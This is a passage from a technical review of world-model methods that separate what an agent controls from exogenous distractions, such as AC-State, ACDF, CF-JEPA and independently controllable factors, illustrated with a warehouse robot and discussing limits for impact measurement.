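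Zhang and colleagues tested this on LeWM, a world model that avoids collapse by keeping its encodings in a bell-shaped distribution. On a flat table, it pushed a T-shaped block to its goal in 94% of attempts. When gravity pulled the block sideways, the success rate was 32%. Retraining the model on data in which 30% of the frames had no action did not help. They then gave it a second output during training, which had to stay the same when they swapped the current action for another but differ between situations, and the success rate rose to 44%.

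When the action varied, the second output varied only about 0.2% as much as the model's full prediction. This is good evidence that the second output does not depend on the action, but weaker evidence that it represents what would have happened anyway, because an output that only identified the current situation would also pass the test. For oversight, the idea still has an advantage over splitting the state, because nobody has to decide whether the block as a whole is controllable.

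### Sorting features by reward as well

*Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) sorts information by whether the agent can control it and whether it matters for the reward. In the paper's example, a person opens a curtain to let in sunlight and startles a bird. The curtain is controllable and relevant, the bird is controllable but irrelevant, the weather is relevant but uncontrollable, and a distant plane is neither controllable nor relevant.

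Their full model has three hidden parts. The part $x$ responds to actions and contributes to the reward. The part $y$ evolves by itself and may add to the reward. The part $z$ can depend on everything but affects nothing outside itself. Training fits all three to recorded images and rewards, and the agent then learns its policy from $x$ alone. The agent can ignore the weather because it adds the same amount to the reward whatever the agent does. Wang, Du and colleagues admit, as Levine and colleagues do, that many divisions fit the same world, and that $x$ could even contain everything. They therefore penalise the amount of information in $x$.

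In one test, a simulated robot faced a television and was rewarded for pressing a button that turned the picture green. The learned $x$ captured the arm, the button and the greenness of the screen, and left out the programme, the lighting and the shaking of the camera. On three other control tasks with videos playing in the background, agents using the method scored 598 on average, against 228 for Dreamer, a world model with an undivided state. Without distractors, Dreamer scored slightly higher, 849 to 801. These experiments used a simpler version without $z$, because the full version took longer to train and sometimes did worse. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) later described the method's performance under distraction as moderate and variable.

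A side effect is something the agent influences but its reward does not measure, like the frightened bird. The full model puts such things in $z$, which the agent ignores, so it discards the information needed to limit side effects.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023) object in *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization* that the parts of the world rarely evolve independently. Their model lets the parts affect one another and keeps everything relevant to the reward, controllable or not. But they call a feature controllable only if the last action affects it directly. When they trained the model on a cart that balances a pole, it labelled the cart's position controllable and the pole's angle uncontrollable, because the force on the cart reaches the pole one step later. The agent can still control the angle indirectly, and must do so to balance the pole, so "uncontrollable" does not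 have its everyday meaning here.

A model can also swap the two labels. Task Informed Abstractions, an older model, divides the world into reward-relevant "signal" and irrelevant "noise". In one comparison by Wang, Du and colleagues, it put the robot's position in the noise and the background in the signal.

In some models, "controllable" only means that a part of the model receives the action as input. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) adds a four-way split to a large pretrained world model and feeds the action into two of the four groups of numbers, which are labelled controllable. On a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1, planning improved from 0.175 to 0.199 on familiar tasks, but it was no better than random in new environments. Jha and colleagues did not test whether the controllable groups capture the effects of actions, and no part of the training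 objective requires them to.

### Removing the action from the uncontrollable part

Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026), in *CF-JEPA*, published in October, do train for this. They adopt the exogenous block model and divide an encoding of 192 numbers into 128 controllable and 64 uncontrollable ones. The encoder learns from four losses:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{forward}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{inverse}} + \beta\, L_{\text{adversarial}} + \gamma\, L_{\text{bell}}.$$

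The forward loss uses one predictor for each part, as in Kooi and colleagues' method, but neither takes the other part as input. The inverse loss trains the encoder so that the action can be predicted from two consecutive values of $z^c$. The adversarial loss trains a small network to predict the action from two consecutive values of $z^u$, while training the encoder to make that prediction fail. The last loss is the one LeWM uses to keep the distribution of its encodings bell-shaped. A planner then uses only $z^c$ to compare the current situation with the goal.

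Byrd and colleagues compared this with plain LeWM and with the model by Ivashkov and colleagues, which has an inverse loss but no split. As distractors, they slid two coloured rectangles along the edges of the image, where they never covered the task. The table gives success rates, with the two rivals' clean scores taken from their original papers:

| Task | LeWM, clean | Inverse loss, clean | CF-JEPA, clean | LeWM, distractors | Inverse loss, distractors | CF-JEPA, distractors |
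|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (a thin jointed arm) | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Moving a cube | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Two rooms | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

With two rectangles, the split made a clear difference only on Reacher, where both comparison models collapsed. More rectangles widened the gap on the other tasks, except the cube. With 64 rectangles, CF-JEPA succeeded at pushing the block 57% of the time, compared with 27% for the model with the plain inverse loss. With 32 rectangles in the two rooms, CF-JEPA succeeded 82% of the time and the inverse-loss model 46%. On the cube, with 128 rectangles, CF-JEPA succeeded 70% of the time and the inverse-loss model 73%. The cube task's robot accepts commands for the position of its gripper, so the planner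 hardly needs to see the robot, and success stayed the same even when the robot was not visible. In another task that did require seeing the arm, with 16 rectangles, CF-JEPA came within two centimetres of the goal in 35% of attempts and the inverse-loss model in 22%.

CF-JEPA is clearly more robust to these distractors, but the experiments don't show that the split is the reason. Of the two older losses, LeWM uses only the bell-shape loss and the other baseline uses only the inverse loss, while CF-JEPA uses both and adds the split and the adversarial loss. A model with both older losses and no split might have done just as well, but Byrd and colleagues don't report testing one.

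### Useful information under the wrong label

CF-JEPA was better at pushing the block with distractors in view (0.87) than without them (0.78). The version trained with distractors also scored 0.87 when Byrd and colleagues removed them, so the lower score came from what the model learned when trained without them. They suggest that the bell-shape loss forces both parts of the encoding to carry some information. A scene without distractors contains nothing uncontrollable, so the encoder puts useful information in $z^u$, which the planner doesn't use. When sliding rectangles are in view, the encoder can fill $z^u$ with information about them instead.

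Probes support this explanation. A probe on $z^c$ explained 10 percentage points more of the variation in the block's position, and 7 points more of the variation in its angle, when the model was trained with distractors than when it was trained without them. Byrd and colleagues report what was missing from the controllable part but not what the uncontrollable part contained, so the leak remains an inference.

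The adversarial loss probably could not prevent this, because it removes only information that reveals the latest action. The block moves only when the pusher touches it, so its position carries little information about most commands. The loss would be even less likely to remove the temperature of a chilled room, which responds to an open door over hours.

The leak caused the planner to fail a few attempts. It is more serious for anyone who trusts the label, because the mislabeled information was about the object the agent was meant to move. An impact penalty computed only from $z^c$ would underestimate the effect of shoving that block, and an overseer who ignored $z^u$ as harmless background could miss the shove. The problem also arose in the least cluttered scene, where an engineer would probably run the first tests.

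To find the error, the engineer would have to take different actions from the same starting point, encode the resulting images, and check whether $z^u$ differs. The model's predictions would not expose it, because the predictor for $z^u$ never receives the action, so its prediction is the same for every action.

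## Delayed influence and multi-step inverse models

Suppose the warehouse robot either shuts the door or leaves it open when it leaves a chilled room, then returns an hour later and makes sure the door is shut. The door now looks the same whichever choice the robot made first, and only the thermometer still shows a difference. A one-step inverse model doesn't need the thermometer, because the door's position just after each command identifies the command. But a model that infers the first choice from one image taken before it and another taken after the robot's second visit can only use the thermometer reading.

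Multi-step inverse models learn from comparisons of this kind. Such a model takes $k$ and the encodings of two observations $k$ steps apart, and predicts only the first action taken between them.

### Guessing the path from where it ended

Efroni and colleagues, who introduced the exogenous block model, built a forerunner called Predictive Path Elimination (PPE). A path is a sequence of actions that the robot fixes in advance and carries out without looking at the results. Every run starts in the same place, such as the charging point. For each state the robot can reach in a given number of steps, PPE stores one path to it. It then extends each stored path by every possible action, runs the longer paths many times in random order, and trains a classifier to predict from the last image which path the robot took.

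If "forward, left" and "left, forward" end at the same shelf, the last image doesn't show which path the robot took, so a good classifier assigns both the same probability. PPE then deletes one of the paths. If the two paths end at different shelves, an image of the first shelf rules out the second path, and PPE keeps both. The clouds don't help the classifier, because the robot chose its path without regard to them.

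Efroni and colleagues prove that, apart from a logarithmic factor, the number of runs PPE needs grows as $S^2A^2H$, where $S$ is the number of endogenous states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the length of a run. This bound does not depend on the number of exogenous states, but it requires the robot's actions to have almost the same effect every time. With 100 states and runs of 20 steps, the probabilities of what follows an action may differ from those of a fully predictable world by at most 1/8,000 in total. A floor on which half of all pushes fail would far exceed that limit.

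In one test, an agent had to find the right sequence for a simulated combination lock with ten possible actions per step. PPE solved locks of up to 40 steps. Of five other methods, one solved the locks with 5 and 10 steps, and the rest solved none. In a second test, on a seven-by-seven grid with coloured ellipses drifting over the image, PPE compared about 200,000 pairs of paths. With 500,000 runs per time step, it never treated two different states as one, and 56 times it treated one state as two. Merging two states is the worse error, because the agent may then never explore one of them, and any list of what the agent influences would also lose a distinction.

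PPE is hard to use outside a simulator, since someone would have to return the whole warehouse to its starting condition before every run.

### AC-State and the smallest encoder

Lamb and colleagues removed the need for restarts. Their method, AC-State (for "Agent Control-Endogenous State"), learns from one long recording. It picks a random moment $t$ and a random delay $k$ of up to $K$ steps, and minimises

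$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AC}}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\,\mathbb{E}_{k \sim \{1,\ldots,K\}} \big[ -\log p\big(a_t \mid \phi(o_t), \phi(o_{t+k}), k\big) \big].$$

With $K = 1$ this is the one-step inverse loss. An encoder that copies the whole image still minimises the loss, so AC-State adds a second rule, which selects the encoder with the fewest distinct outputs among all those that reach the lowest possible loss. The loss stops the encoder from merging states when the robot's first action affects which of them it reaches. The second rule makes the encoder merge everything else, including all cloud patterns over the same robot position.

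No one can search through all possible encoders, so Lamb and colleagues add penalties for storing information. They also replace each encoding with the nearest entry in a learned codebook, which limits the number of different outputs. The codebook needs somewhat more entries than there are states. In a maze with 68 endogenous states, AC-State recovered the structure perfectly with 80 entries, but with 50 the agent visited only 80.9% of the states.

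They prove that, with unlimited data and $K$ equal to the length of the longest shortest path between any two endogenous states, no encoder with fewer distinct outputs than there are endogenous states reaches the lowest loss. To sketch the proof, suppose the robot can get from one starting state to either state $x$ or state $y$ in exactly $h$ steps. If some first action can lead to $x$ but not to $y$, then the two endings imply different probabilities for that action, and merging them raises the loss. Otherwise, the robot can reach both from the next state in $h-1$ steps, and the same argument applies there. With one step left, different endings require different actions, so the action probabilities must differ at some state along the way, and merging $x$ and $y$ raises the loss.

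The theorem assumes that each observation reveals the full state, that actions have fixed effects, and that the policy ignores the exogenous state while still trying every action in every state. The number of endogenous states must also be finite. Lamb and colleagues say this makes the method infeasible for a robot with many joints or many objects to handle, because the number of combinations becomes too large.

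The robot must also be able to get from any endogenous state to any other. As Lamb and colleagues point out, this rules out irreversible changes, such as a robot that breaks down for good. It also rules out goods that spoil. Somebody who wants to limit a robot's impact cares most about irreversible changes, but the guarantee does not cover worlds where they can happen.

### A robot arm, nine mazes and a house

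The best evidence for AC-State comes from the 14,000 images of the robot arm with the television in view. AC-State distinguished positions that a one-step model merged. Lamb and colleagues also compared the movements implied by the learned codes with the arm's true movements. The average error was 0.52% for AC-State, 16.6% for the one-step model, and between 66% and 82% for three methods that don't predict actions.

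A second test placed nine mazes side by side in one image. The agent moved through one maze, and eight other agents moved at random through the rest. After 3,000 steps, AC-State separated the agent's position from the other eight almost perfectly. Lamb and colleagues then made exploration harder by adding actions that sent the agent back to its starting point. If a third of actions do this, an agent acting at random has a 1.7% chance of lasting ten steps without a reset. Random exploration reached at most a quarter of the maze. When the agent used its learned codes to plan trips to rarely visited states, it reached all 68 states in the maze within 25,000 steps. Agents that planned with features from the three methods without action prediction reached 20 to 25.

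The third test used Matterport, a simulator built from images of real houses. An agent took 20,000 steps between viewpoints while its camera tilted up or down at random. AC-State kept the viewpoint and dropped the tilt, whereas the three rival methods kept both. This result is weaker than the other two because the "action" the model had to predict was the next viewpoint, so the training targets already contained the agent's positions.

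In all three tests, the agent moves from place to place, and each move is visible immediately. The longer comparisons helped to tell distant places apart. None of the tests included an effect that appears only after a delay, such as the warming of the chilled room.

### Two rooms that three steps cannot separate

Levine and colleagues found a gap in the proof. The proof requires that the robot can reach every state in *exactly* $D$ steps, where $D$ is the length of the shortest route between the two states farthest apart. But the assumption guarantees only that it can do so in *at most* $D$ steps. They use a four-state example to show that the difference matters.

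In warehouse terms, the robot starts at a loading bay and can choose between two rounds. The cold round takes three steps, from the bay to an aisle, then to the chilled room, then back to the bay. The dry round takes two, to the storeroom and back. Away from the bay, both commands have the same effect, so the robot has a choice only at the bay. The longest trip, for example from the storeroom to the chilled room, takes three steps, so $D = 3$. The table shows where the robot can be after it leaves the bay.

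| Steps since the bay | If it first chose the cold round | If it first chose the dry round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aisle | Storeroom |
| 2 | Chilled room | Bay |
| 3 | Bay | Aisle or storeroom |
| 4 | Aisle or storeroom | Chilled room or bay |

Suppose the encoder gives the chilled room and the storeroom the same code. A model with $K = 3$ can still infer the first choice every time, because it also receives $k$. The shared code indicates the dry round after one step, the cold round after two, and the dry round after three. Merging the two rooms therefore does not raise the loss, and the rule that prefers the smallest encoder makes AC-State merge states it should keep apart. Four steps after leaving the bay, however, the robot may be in either room, depending on its first choice. With $K = 4$, the model can no longer always infer that choice from the shared code, so the loss rises and the encoder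 has to separate the rooms.

Levine and colleagues define the witness distance between two states as the smallest $k$ for which the robot can reach both from some third state in exactly $k$ steps. For the chilled room and the storeroom, it is four. They prove that the witness distance, when it is finite, never exceeds $2D^2 + D$, which is 21 steps when $D$ is 3 and 5,050 steps in a warehouse where the longest trip takes 50. They also construct arbitrarily large worlds in which AC-State fails at every horizon up to about $D^2/2$, so no general bound can be much lower.

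Looking further ahead also takes more data. In a simulated world with ten states, where the longest trip takes nine steps, AC-State needed $K = 22$ to work reliably. With that $K$, it found the correct states in 98% of trials with 16,000 steps of data, but in only 2% with 4,000. When Levine and colleagues raised $K$ to 30 as a precaution, the success rate with 16,000 steps fell to 30%.

### Rounds of equal length

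No horizon is long enough if the robot's movements are periodic, meaning that it can return to a state only after a multiple of some fixed number of steps greater than one. Suppose the dry round gets an extra stop, a passage on the way to the storeroom, so that both rounds take three steps. Starting from the bay, the robot is in the aisle or the passage after one step, in one of the two rooms after two, and back at the bay after three, when its first choice no longer makes any difference. It can never reach the aisle and the chilled room in the same number of steps, so their witness distance is infinite. Whatever the value of $K$, AC-State can give the aisle and the chilled room one code, and the passage and the storeroom another.

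The repaired method, ACDF, adds a forward model that predicts the next code from the current code and the action:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACDF}}(\phi) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{AC}}(\phi) + \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[-\log q\big(\phi(o_{t+1}) \mid \phi(o_t), a_t\big)\big].$$

If the aisle and the chilled room share a code, that code sometimes leads to itself and sometimes to the bay, so the forward model cannot reliably predict the next code. Giving the two places separate codes removes the error. Levine and colleagues prove that the smallest encoder that minimises both parts is a valid endogenous state, provided $K$ is at least the largest finite witness distance. A long enough horizon is still necessary with the forward model. In the four-state world, the chilled room and the storeroom both lead straight to the bay, so the forward model predicts perfectly even when those two rooms share a code.

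A valid endogenous state may also contain less than an overseer expects. The circular track with six stations, where a one-step model gave stations 1 and 4 the same code, is also periodic, because the robot has to move at every step and so alternates between odd and even stations. The three merged codes show how far it has travelled around the track up to a multiple of three stations, and $k$ shows whether that distance is odd or even. Together these determine its displacement, so merging doesn't make the inverse model less accurate at any horizon. The forward model also predicts the merged codes without error, so ACDF would return the same three codes. This is correct under Levine and colleagues' definition, because no action can change the alternation between odd and even stations, which makes it exogenous.

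But the robot does influence which room it is in. From station 3, "forward" takes it to the storeroom and "back" keeps it in the chilled room. Neither the codes nor the alternation alone shows which room it is in, so an overseer who reads only the endogenous state would not know which room the robot has just chosen.

### An edge case, and a test with images

Levine and colleagues themselves describe the failures of AC-State as "edge cases". The original horizon $K = D$ is enough if even one endogenous state can be followed by itself. Adding a third command, "wait", to the six-station track would meet this condition. If the robot picks its commands at random, a three-step path from station 1 back to station 1 begins with "wait" in three of seven cases, while one from station 1 to station 4 never does, so stations 1 and 4 need different codes. The real robot arm met the condition because it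 stayed put whenever a wall blocked its move, which fits with AC-State's good results there.

A robot that can wait does not always satisfy the condition, though, because the whole warehouse has to be able to settle. If the chilled room is warming up while the robot stands still, the endogenous state is still changing.

Levine and colleagues tested the repair on images by building a periodic version of the nine mazes. Each maze was a track of 40 positions on which the agent usually moved forward regardless of its action. At every fifth position, one action made it jump by a multiple of ten positions, so it could return to a position only after a multiple of ten steps. An encoder passed if the agent reached the goal in at least 98% of 1,000 attempts when it planned a route using the encoder's codes and followed it without further observations. AC-State passed in 1 of 20 training runs and ACDF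 in 19 of 20, with the remaining ACDF run at 97.5%. Both methods passed every time on the original mazes.

The repair clearly worked, but the result provides little evidence about long horizons. The largest finite witness distance on this track was ten, so the theorem requires $K = 10$. In preliminary runs, ACDF failed every time with $K = 10$ and with $K = 5$. The successful version used $K = 1$, which makes it a one-step inverse model combined with a forward model.

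### How the signal fades

Long horizons are difficult partly because later events bury the trace of the first action. Suppose the robot nudges a trolley along a rail $k$ times, and each nudge is an independent random number with a bell-shaped distribution and a variance of one. The trolley's total displacement has a variance of $k$. If we know the first nudge, the variance that remains is $k - 1$. The mutual information between the first nudge and the total is therefore

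$$I(A_1; X_k) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{k}{k-1}.$$

That is 0.35 nats after 2 nudges, 0.053 after 10 and 0.005 after 100 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The robot's first nudge still influences where the trolley ends up after 100 nudges, and with unlimited data an encoder would have to keep the trolley's position. With limited data, a gain of 0.005 nats is hard to distinguish from chance patterns, and a penalty on stored information may well outweigh it.

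The fading depends on what the world does with a disturbance. Suppose that before each new nudge, the displacement so far shrinks by 10%, as it would if a weak spring pulled the trolley back, or grows by 10%, as it might on a hump in the floor. The same calculation gives these values in nats:

| Earlier displacement | $k = 2$ | $k = 10$ | $k = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks by 10% per step | 0.30 | 0.016 | Below 0.000000001 |
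| Stays as it is | 0.35 | 0.053 | 0.005 |
| Grows by 10% per step | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.095 |

A chilled room with a working refrigeration unit behaves like the trolley on the spring. The unit slowly removes the warmth that an open door let in, and every later opening lets in more. An inverse model that compares the room's temperature before the first opening with its temperature long afterwards will find almost no trace of that opening, even if the warmth has spoiled the goods. A stack of boxes that starts to lean behaves like the trolley on the hump, because a small early push decides which way it falls. Some effects don't fade at all. If nobody touches a door after the robot shuts it, an inverse model can infer the robot's choice from the door's position after any delay.

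### Effects that grow

Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, study systems in which small differences grow, such as a pole balanced upright on a cart. A controller can keep the pole up only if its encodings show which way the pole is starting to tip. Toso and colleagues prove that a world model trained with a forward loss and a bell-shape loss, as LeWM is, can reach the lowest possible loss and still discard this information. Its encodings vary and its predictions are perfect, but the encodings describe only the parts of the system that would settle on their own.

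Their remedy is an endpoint inverse loss. A network $g$ receives the first and last encodings of a stretch of $H$ steps and has to recover every action in between:

$$(\hat{a}_t, \ldots, \hat{a}_{t+H-1}) = g(z_t, z_{t+H}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{j=0}^{H-1} \lVert \hat{a}_{t+j} - a_{t+j} \rVert^2.$$

For linear systems, Toso and colleagues prove that if this loss reaches zero on sufficiently varied actions, the encoder has kept every direction in which the actions can move the state within $H$ steps. Exact recovery is possible only over short stretches, because the encoding must contain at least as many numbers as the actions it has to reveal. The cart and pole have four state variables and one motor, so exact recovery is limited to four steps. Over longer stretches, the loss favours keeping these directions but doesn't guarantee it. The proof also doesn't apply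 to worlds with discrete states, like the stations on the track. Levine and colleagues had considered fixing AC-State by predicting the whole action sequence, but found a world with six endogenous states in which the smallest encoder that minimises such a loss has only five codes.

On a simulated cart and pole with images as input, Toso and colleagues computed a standard feedback controller from each learned model. The controller kept the pole up in all ten trials with the endpoint loss and in none with the bell-shape loss. But two planners that repeatedly searched for good actions with the full model succeeded in at least nine of ten trials even with the bell-shape loss. The model trained with that loss therefore contained information about the tipping pole, but not in a form the simple controller could use. The difference between the losses was larger for a simulated two-legged walker.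 Planning with the endpoint model moved it forward 9.15 metres on average, compared with less than 0.7 metres for the models with the bell-shape loss and 14.43 metres for planning with the simulator itself.

In a maze where nothing is unstable, the endpoint loss brought no clear benefit. With the same search-based planner, the models trained with its two versions reached the goal in nine and ten of ten trials, and the model trained with the bell-shape loss reached it in nine. A second theorem suggests that the endpoint loss should help when a system has unstable directions. As $H$ grows, the directions in which actions move a linear system most converge to the unstable ones. A disturbance that dies away, like the warmth in a refrigerated room, makes up a shrinking share of the actions' effect, so lengthening the stretch does little to make the encoder retain it.

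## Factors that can be controlled one at a time

An encoder can keep everything a robot influences but mix separate factors in the same numbers. Suppose one number in its output is the warehouse robot's position in the aisle plus the height of its arm, and another is the position minus the height. Half the sum of these two numbers gives the position, and half their difference gives the height, so an inverse model could still use them. But an engineer who wanted to know whether the robot had moved its arm would have to calculate the height first.

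In *Independently Controllable Features*, Bengio, Thomas and colleagues (2017) proposed that an agent can learn a better representation of its observations by trying out actions. They use "factor" to mean a separate way in which observations vary, such as the position of an object. They hypothesized that for some of the true factors, there is "a policy which will modify that factor only". For example, an agent might be able to push an object around without disturbing anything else.

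### Rewarding a change in a single feature

The method starts from an autoencoder, which pairs an encoder $f$ with a decoder $g$ that redraws the image from the encoder's output. A decoder can redraw the robot equally well from the sum and difference as from the position and height, so the quality of the drawing doesn't favour either. Bengio and colleagues therefore pair each feature $f_k$ with its own policy $\pi_k$, and measure the feature's selectivity, which is its share of the total change:

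$$\text{sel}(s, a, k) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\frac{|f_k(s') - f_k(s)|}{\sum_{j} |f_{j}(s') - f_{j}(s)|}\right].$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the observations before and after action $a$. Selectivity is 1 if only feature $k$ changes, and 0 if other features change and $k$ does not. *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017), a longer paper by the same group, combines it with the drawing error in one quantity to minimise:

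$$\mathbb{E}_s\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert s - g(f(s)) \rVert^2\right] \;-\; \lambda \sum_k \mathbb{E}_s\left[\sum_a \pi_k(a \mid s)\, \text{sel}(s, a, k)\right].$$

Selectivity is the reward for each policy, so each policy shifts towards actions that change its own feature and no other. The same term also adjusts the encoder so that each feature responds more exclusively to the actions its policy chooses.

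For the robot, suppose one command rolls it one unit to the right and another raises its arm by one unit:

| Command | Selectivity of position and height | Selectivity of sum and difference |
|---|---|---|
| Roll right | 1 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| Raise arm | 0 and 1 | ½ and ½ |

If each policy picks the best command for its feature, the selectivities add up to 2 with separate features and 1 with the muddled ones, so training favours the separate features.

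### From a numbered list to a continuous family

A fixed list of features suits a scene that always contains the same objects. If the warehouse holds three boxes today and nine tomorrow, "feature 3" has no stable meaning. The group's later version replaces the number $k$ with a vector $\varphi$, which a network generates from the current encoding $h$ and some random noise. The vector describes a change to bring about, and a policy $\pi_\varphi$ tries to bring it about. Thomas, Beaudoin and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world*, score the result $h'$ by

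$$\mathcal{S}(h, \varphi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{A(h', h, \varphi)}{\mathbb{E}_{\varphi'}[A(h', h, \varphi')]}\right], \qquad A(h', h, \varphi) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h' - (h + \varphi) \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Thomas and colleagues used two versions of the closeness $A$. In this one, $A$ is 1 when the encoding changed exactly as $\varphi$ described. The denominator is the average closeness over all the changes the agent might have attempted. If there are four equally likely changes with very different results, and the agent always succeeds, the average is about ¼ and the score is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. They prove that the expected score is at most the mutual information between $\varphi$ and the new encoding, given the old one, so the score is closely related to empowerment.

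The score would also be 2 bits if each of the four policies moved the robot and its arm together, as long as the four results differed. This version rewards changes that are easy to tell apart, regardless of how many things change at once, so it loses part of the original hypothesis.

### Squares, digits and a switch

In the first test, four actions moved a 2×2-pixel square up, down, left and right on a 12×12 grid. The encoder learned two features that followed the square's horizontal position and two that followed its vertical position. A plain autoencoder reconstructed the square equally well but did not separate the coordinates. Training still worked when the environment replaced up to half of the actions with a random action or no action.

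A second test had two handwritten digits, each with its own four movement commands. The researchers dropped the drawing error and trained on selectivity alone. Learning was slower, but each of the four coordinates had at least one feature that followed it almost linearly.

Thomas and colleagues tried the continuous version in MazeBase, a set of simple two-dimensional games, with 64×64-pixel images. The method found four changes, one for each direction of movement. The agent also had a duplicate "up" action, which the method grouped with the original, and a diagonal action, which did not get its own factor. In a five-step run on a 4×4 grid, they observed a policy that apparently walked to a switch and then kept toggling it. But the network that generates $\varphi$ kept producing only some of the possible changes, and they describe the learning algorithm as unstable.

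The test worlds are very small, and the evidence is mostly plots. None of the tests included objects that pushed or carried one another, or effects that appeared after a policy had ended. The group also concedes that the method cannot account for other agents or things that change by themselves.

*Disentangling Controllable and Uncontrollable Factors of Variation by Interacting with the World* (Sawada, 2018) added obstacles that moved at random. The original method still tracked the object the agent controlled, but left the obstacles out of its drawings. Sawada then added a second encoder for the obstacles. When both encoders were trained from scratch, they confused the two kinds of object, and in one scene the network for obstacles drew the controllable object. Training the controllable part first, with the original method, fixed the problem.

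### Two boxes, a lever and a light switch

Concluding that selective features are the true factors of the world requires assuming that true factors can change one at a time, that the agent has the skill to change them one at a time, and that anything it can change separately is a true factor. Ordinary warehouse equipment can make each of these assumptions false.

Suppose two boxes are strapped tightly together, so the agent can't push one without moving the other. The encoder can use one feature for the position of the pair, and the decoder can draw both boxes from it. This is accurate while the strap holds. If the strap snaps and one box stays behind, the encoder has no feature for the gap between them, because the gap never varied in training.

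A subtler error can arise when one control moves two objects. Suppose a lever raises loading doors A and B by one unit each, while a hand crank raises only B. If the features are the heights of the two doors, the crank has a selectivity of 1 for B, but the lever has a selectivity of only ½ for A, for a total of 1.5. If the features are the height of A and the difference in height between the doors, the lever changes only the first and the crank only the second, for a total of 2. Training therefore favours the second pair of features. An overseer who mistook the height difference for the height of door B would conclude that the lever does not move door B, although it raises that door every time.

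Some features can change only after another has changed. For example, a robot has to drive to a light switch before it can flip it. If policies last one step and the robot is at the switch in one state out of 50, the light's average selectivity is at most 0.02, so this part of the training hardly rewards a feature for the light. If a longer policy drives the robot four units and then flips the switch, the position changes by four and the light by one, so the light's selectivity is still only 0.2. It reaches 1 if the robot also drives back to where it started. A later section covers longer chains of this kind.

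Longer policies are thus the obvious remedy for a lack of skill, but they undermine the last assumption. If each policy lasts two steps, the muddled encoder's features also have perfect selectivity. "Roll right, then raise the arm" increases the sum by two and leaves the difference unchanged, while "roll right, then lower the arm" increases the difference by two and leaves the sum unchanged. More generally, an agent that can reach every combination of position and height can change any feature, however artificial, without changing the others, by going to a state where only that feature differs.

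This suggests that selectivity finds the true factors only when the agent's basic commands line up with them. A preference for short policies would restore the separate features here, because the agent can change each one with a single command. But if every command moved a robot's wheels and arm together, the sum and difference could be the easiest features to change.

### Symmetries instead of single changes

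*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) gives a more general account of what it means to separate factors. It starts from symmetries, which are transformations that change some properties of the world and leave others unchanged. Its example is an object on a grid that can move in four directions and change colour around a colour wheel. An object that leaves the grid on one side reappears on the other.

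These transformations form a group, which means that any two of them combine into another and that each has an inverse that undoes it. The group splits into horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes. An encoding is disentangled with respect to this split if it has a separate part for each of the three, and each part responds only to its own kind of transformation. The encoding must also change in step with the world, so that for every transformation $g$ and state $w$,

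$$f(g \cdot w) = g \cdot f(w).$$

A part may contain several numbers. For example, orientation in three dimensions belongs in a single part under this definition. It does not split into three separate angles, because turning an object by 90° about one axis and then another gives a different result from making the same turns in the opposite order.

Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that a group can also split in unnatural ways that mix colour with position. They suggest that agents could discover the natural split by acting, but leave the method to future work.

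*Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat, 2019) proves that still images are not enough to learn this kind of representation. Suppose that repeating an action changes an object's colour from red to green to blue and back to red in one world, but from red to blue to green and back to red in another. Both worlds can produce the same collection of images, so a learner can tell them apart only from a record of actions and their results.

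Interaction is necessary, but their experiment suggests that it isn't sufficient. They trained an encoder on the movements of a single disc on a plane with wrap-around edges. The encoder separated horizontal from vertical position when they fixed in advance which numbers in its output each action could change. Without that restriction, it still represented the effects of the actions correctly but mixed the two coordinates.

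Ordinary obstacles and irreversible acts also cause problems for the account. Eating an item has no inverse, so Caselles-Dupré and colleagues exclude it from the symmetries. Dean, Alonso and Mondragón (2023), in *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world*, examined a wrap-around grid of four cells, where sequences of moves have only four distinct overall effects. Adding one wall raises the number to 26, and the effects no longer form a group. The agent can still return to where it started, but "left" doesn't always undo "right", because a move into the wall does nothing. Adding a block that the agent can push also stops the effects from forming a group.

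*Groupoid-Based Internal State Representations for Reinforcement Learning with Local Symmetries* (Opperman, Alonso and Mondragón, 2026) replaces groups with groupoids, in which a symmetry may hold between some states and not others. Its agents learned faster than a standard algorithm in large environments with many such partial symmetries.

### What later work kept

Later researchers mostly kept the idea that an action affects few factors, but relaxed the requirement that it affect only one. In *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Stone and colleagues (2024) still train one skill component for each factor, but they usually give the agent the factors instead of having it discover them. They reward each component for influencing its own factor and penalise it for influencing others. The penalty has a weight of only 0.1, because an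 agent may have to move a tool to move something else.

Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2024) show in *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* that actions can separate factors even when each action affects several of them, under assumptions discussed in the next section. Some factors may stay mixed, depending on which actions affect which factors.

The closest successor is Action-Controllable Factorization, which Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025) introduced in *From Pixels to Factors*. It compares each action with doing nothing, $a_0$, through the ratio

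$$\log \frac{T(s' \mid s, a)}{T(s' \mid s, a_0)},$$

where $T$ is the probability of the next state. Factors that the action does not affect contribute equally to the top and bottom of the fraction, so they cancel. This requires data in which the agent sometimes does nothing, but it no longer requires a separate policy for each feature.

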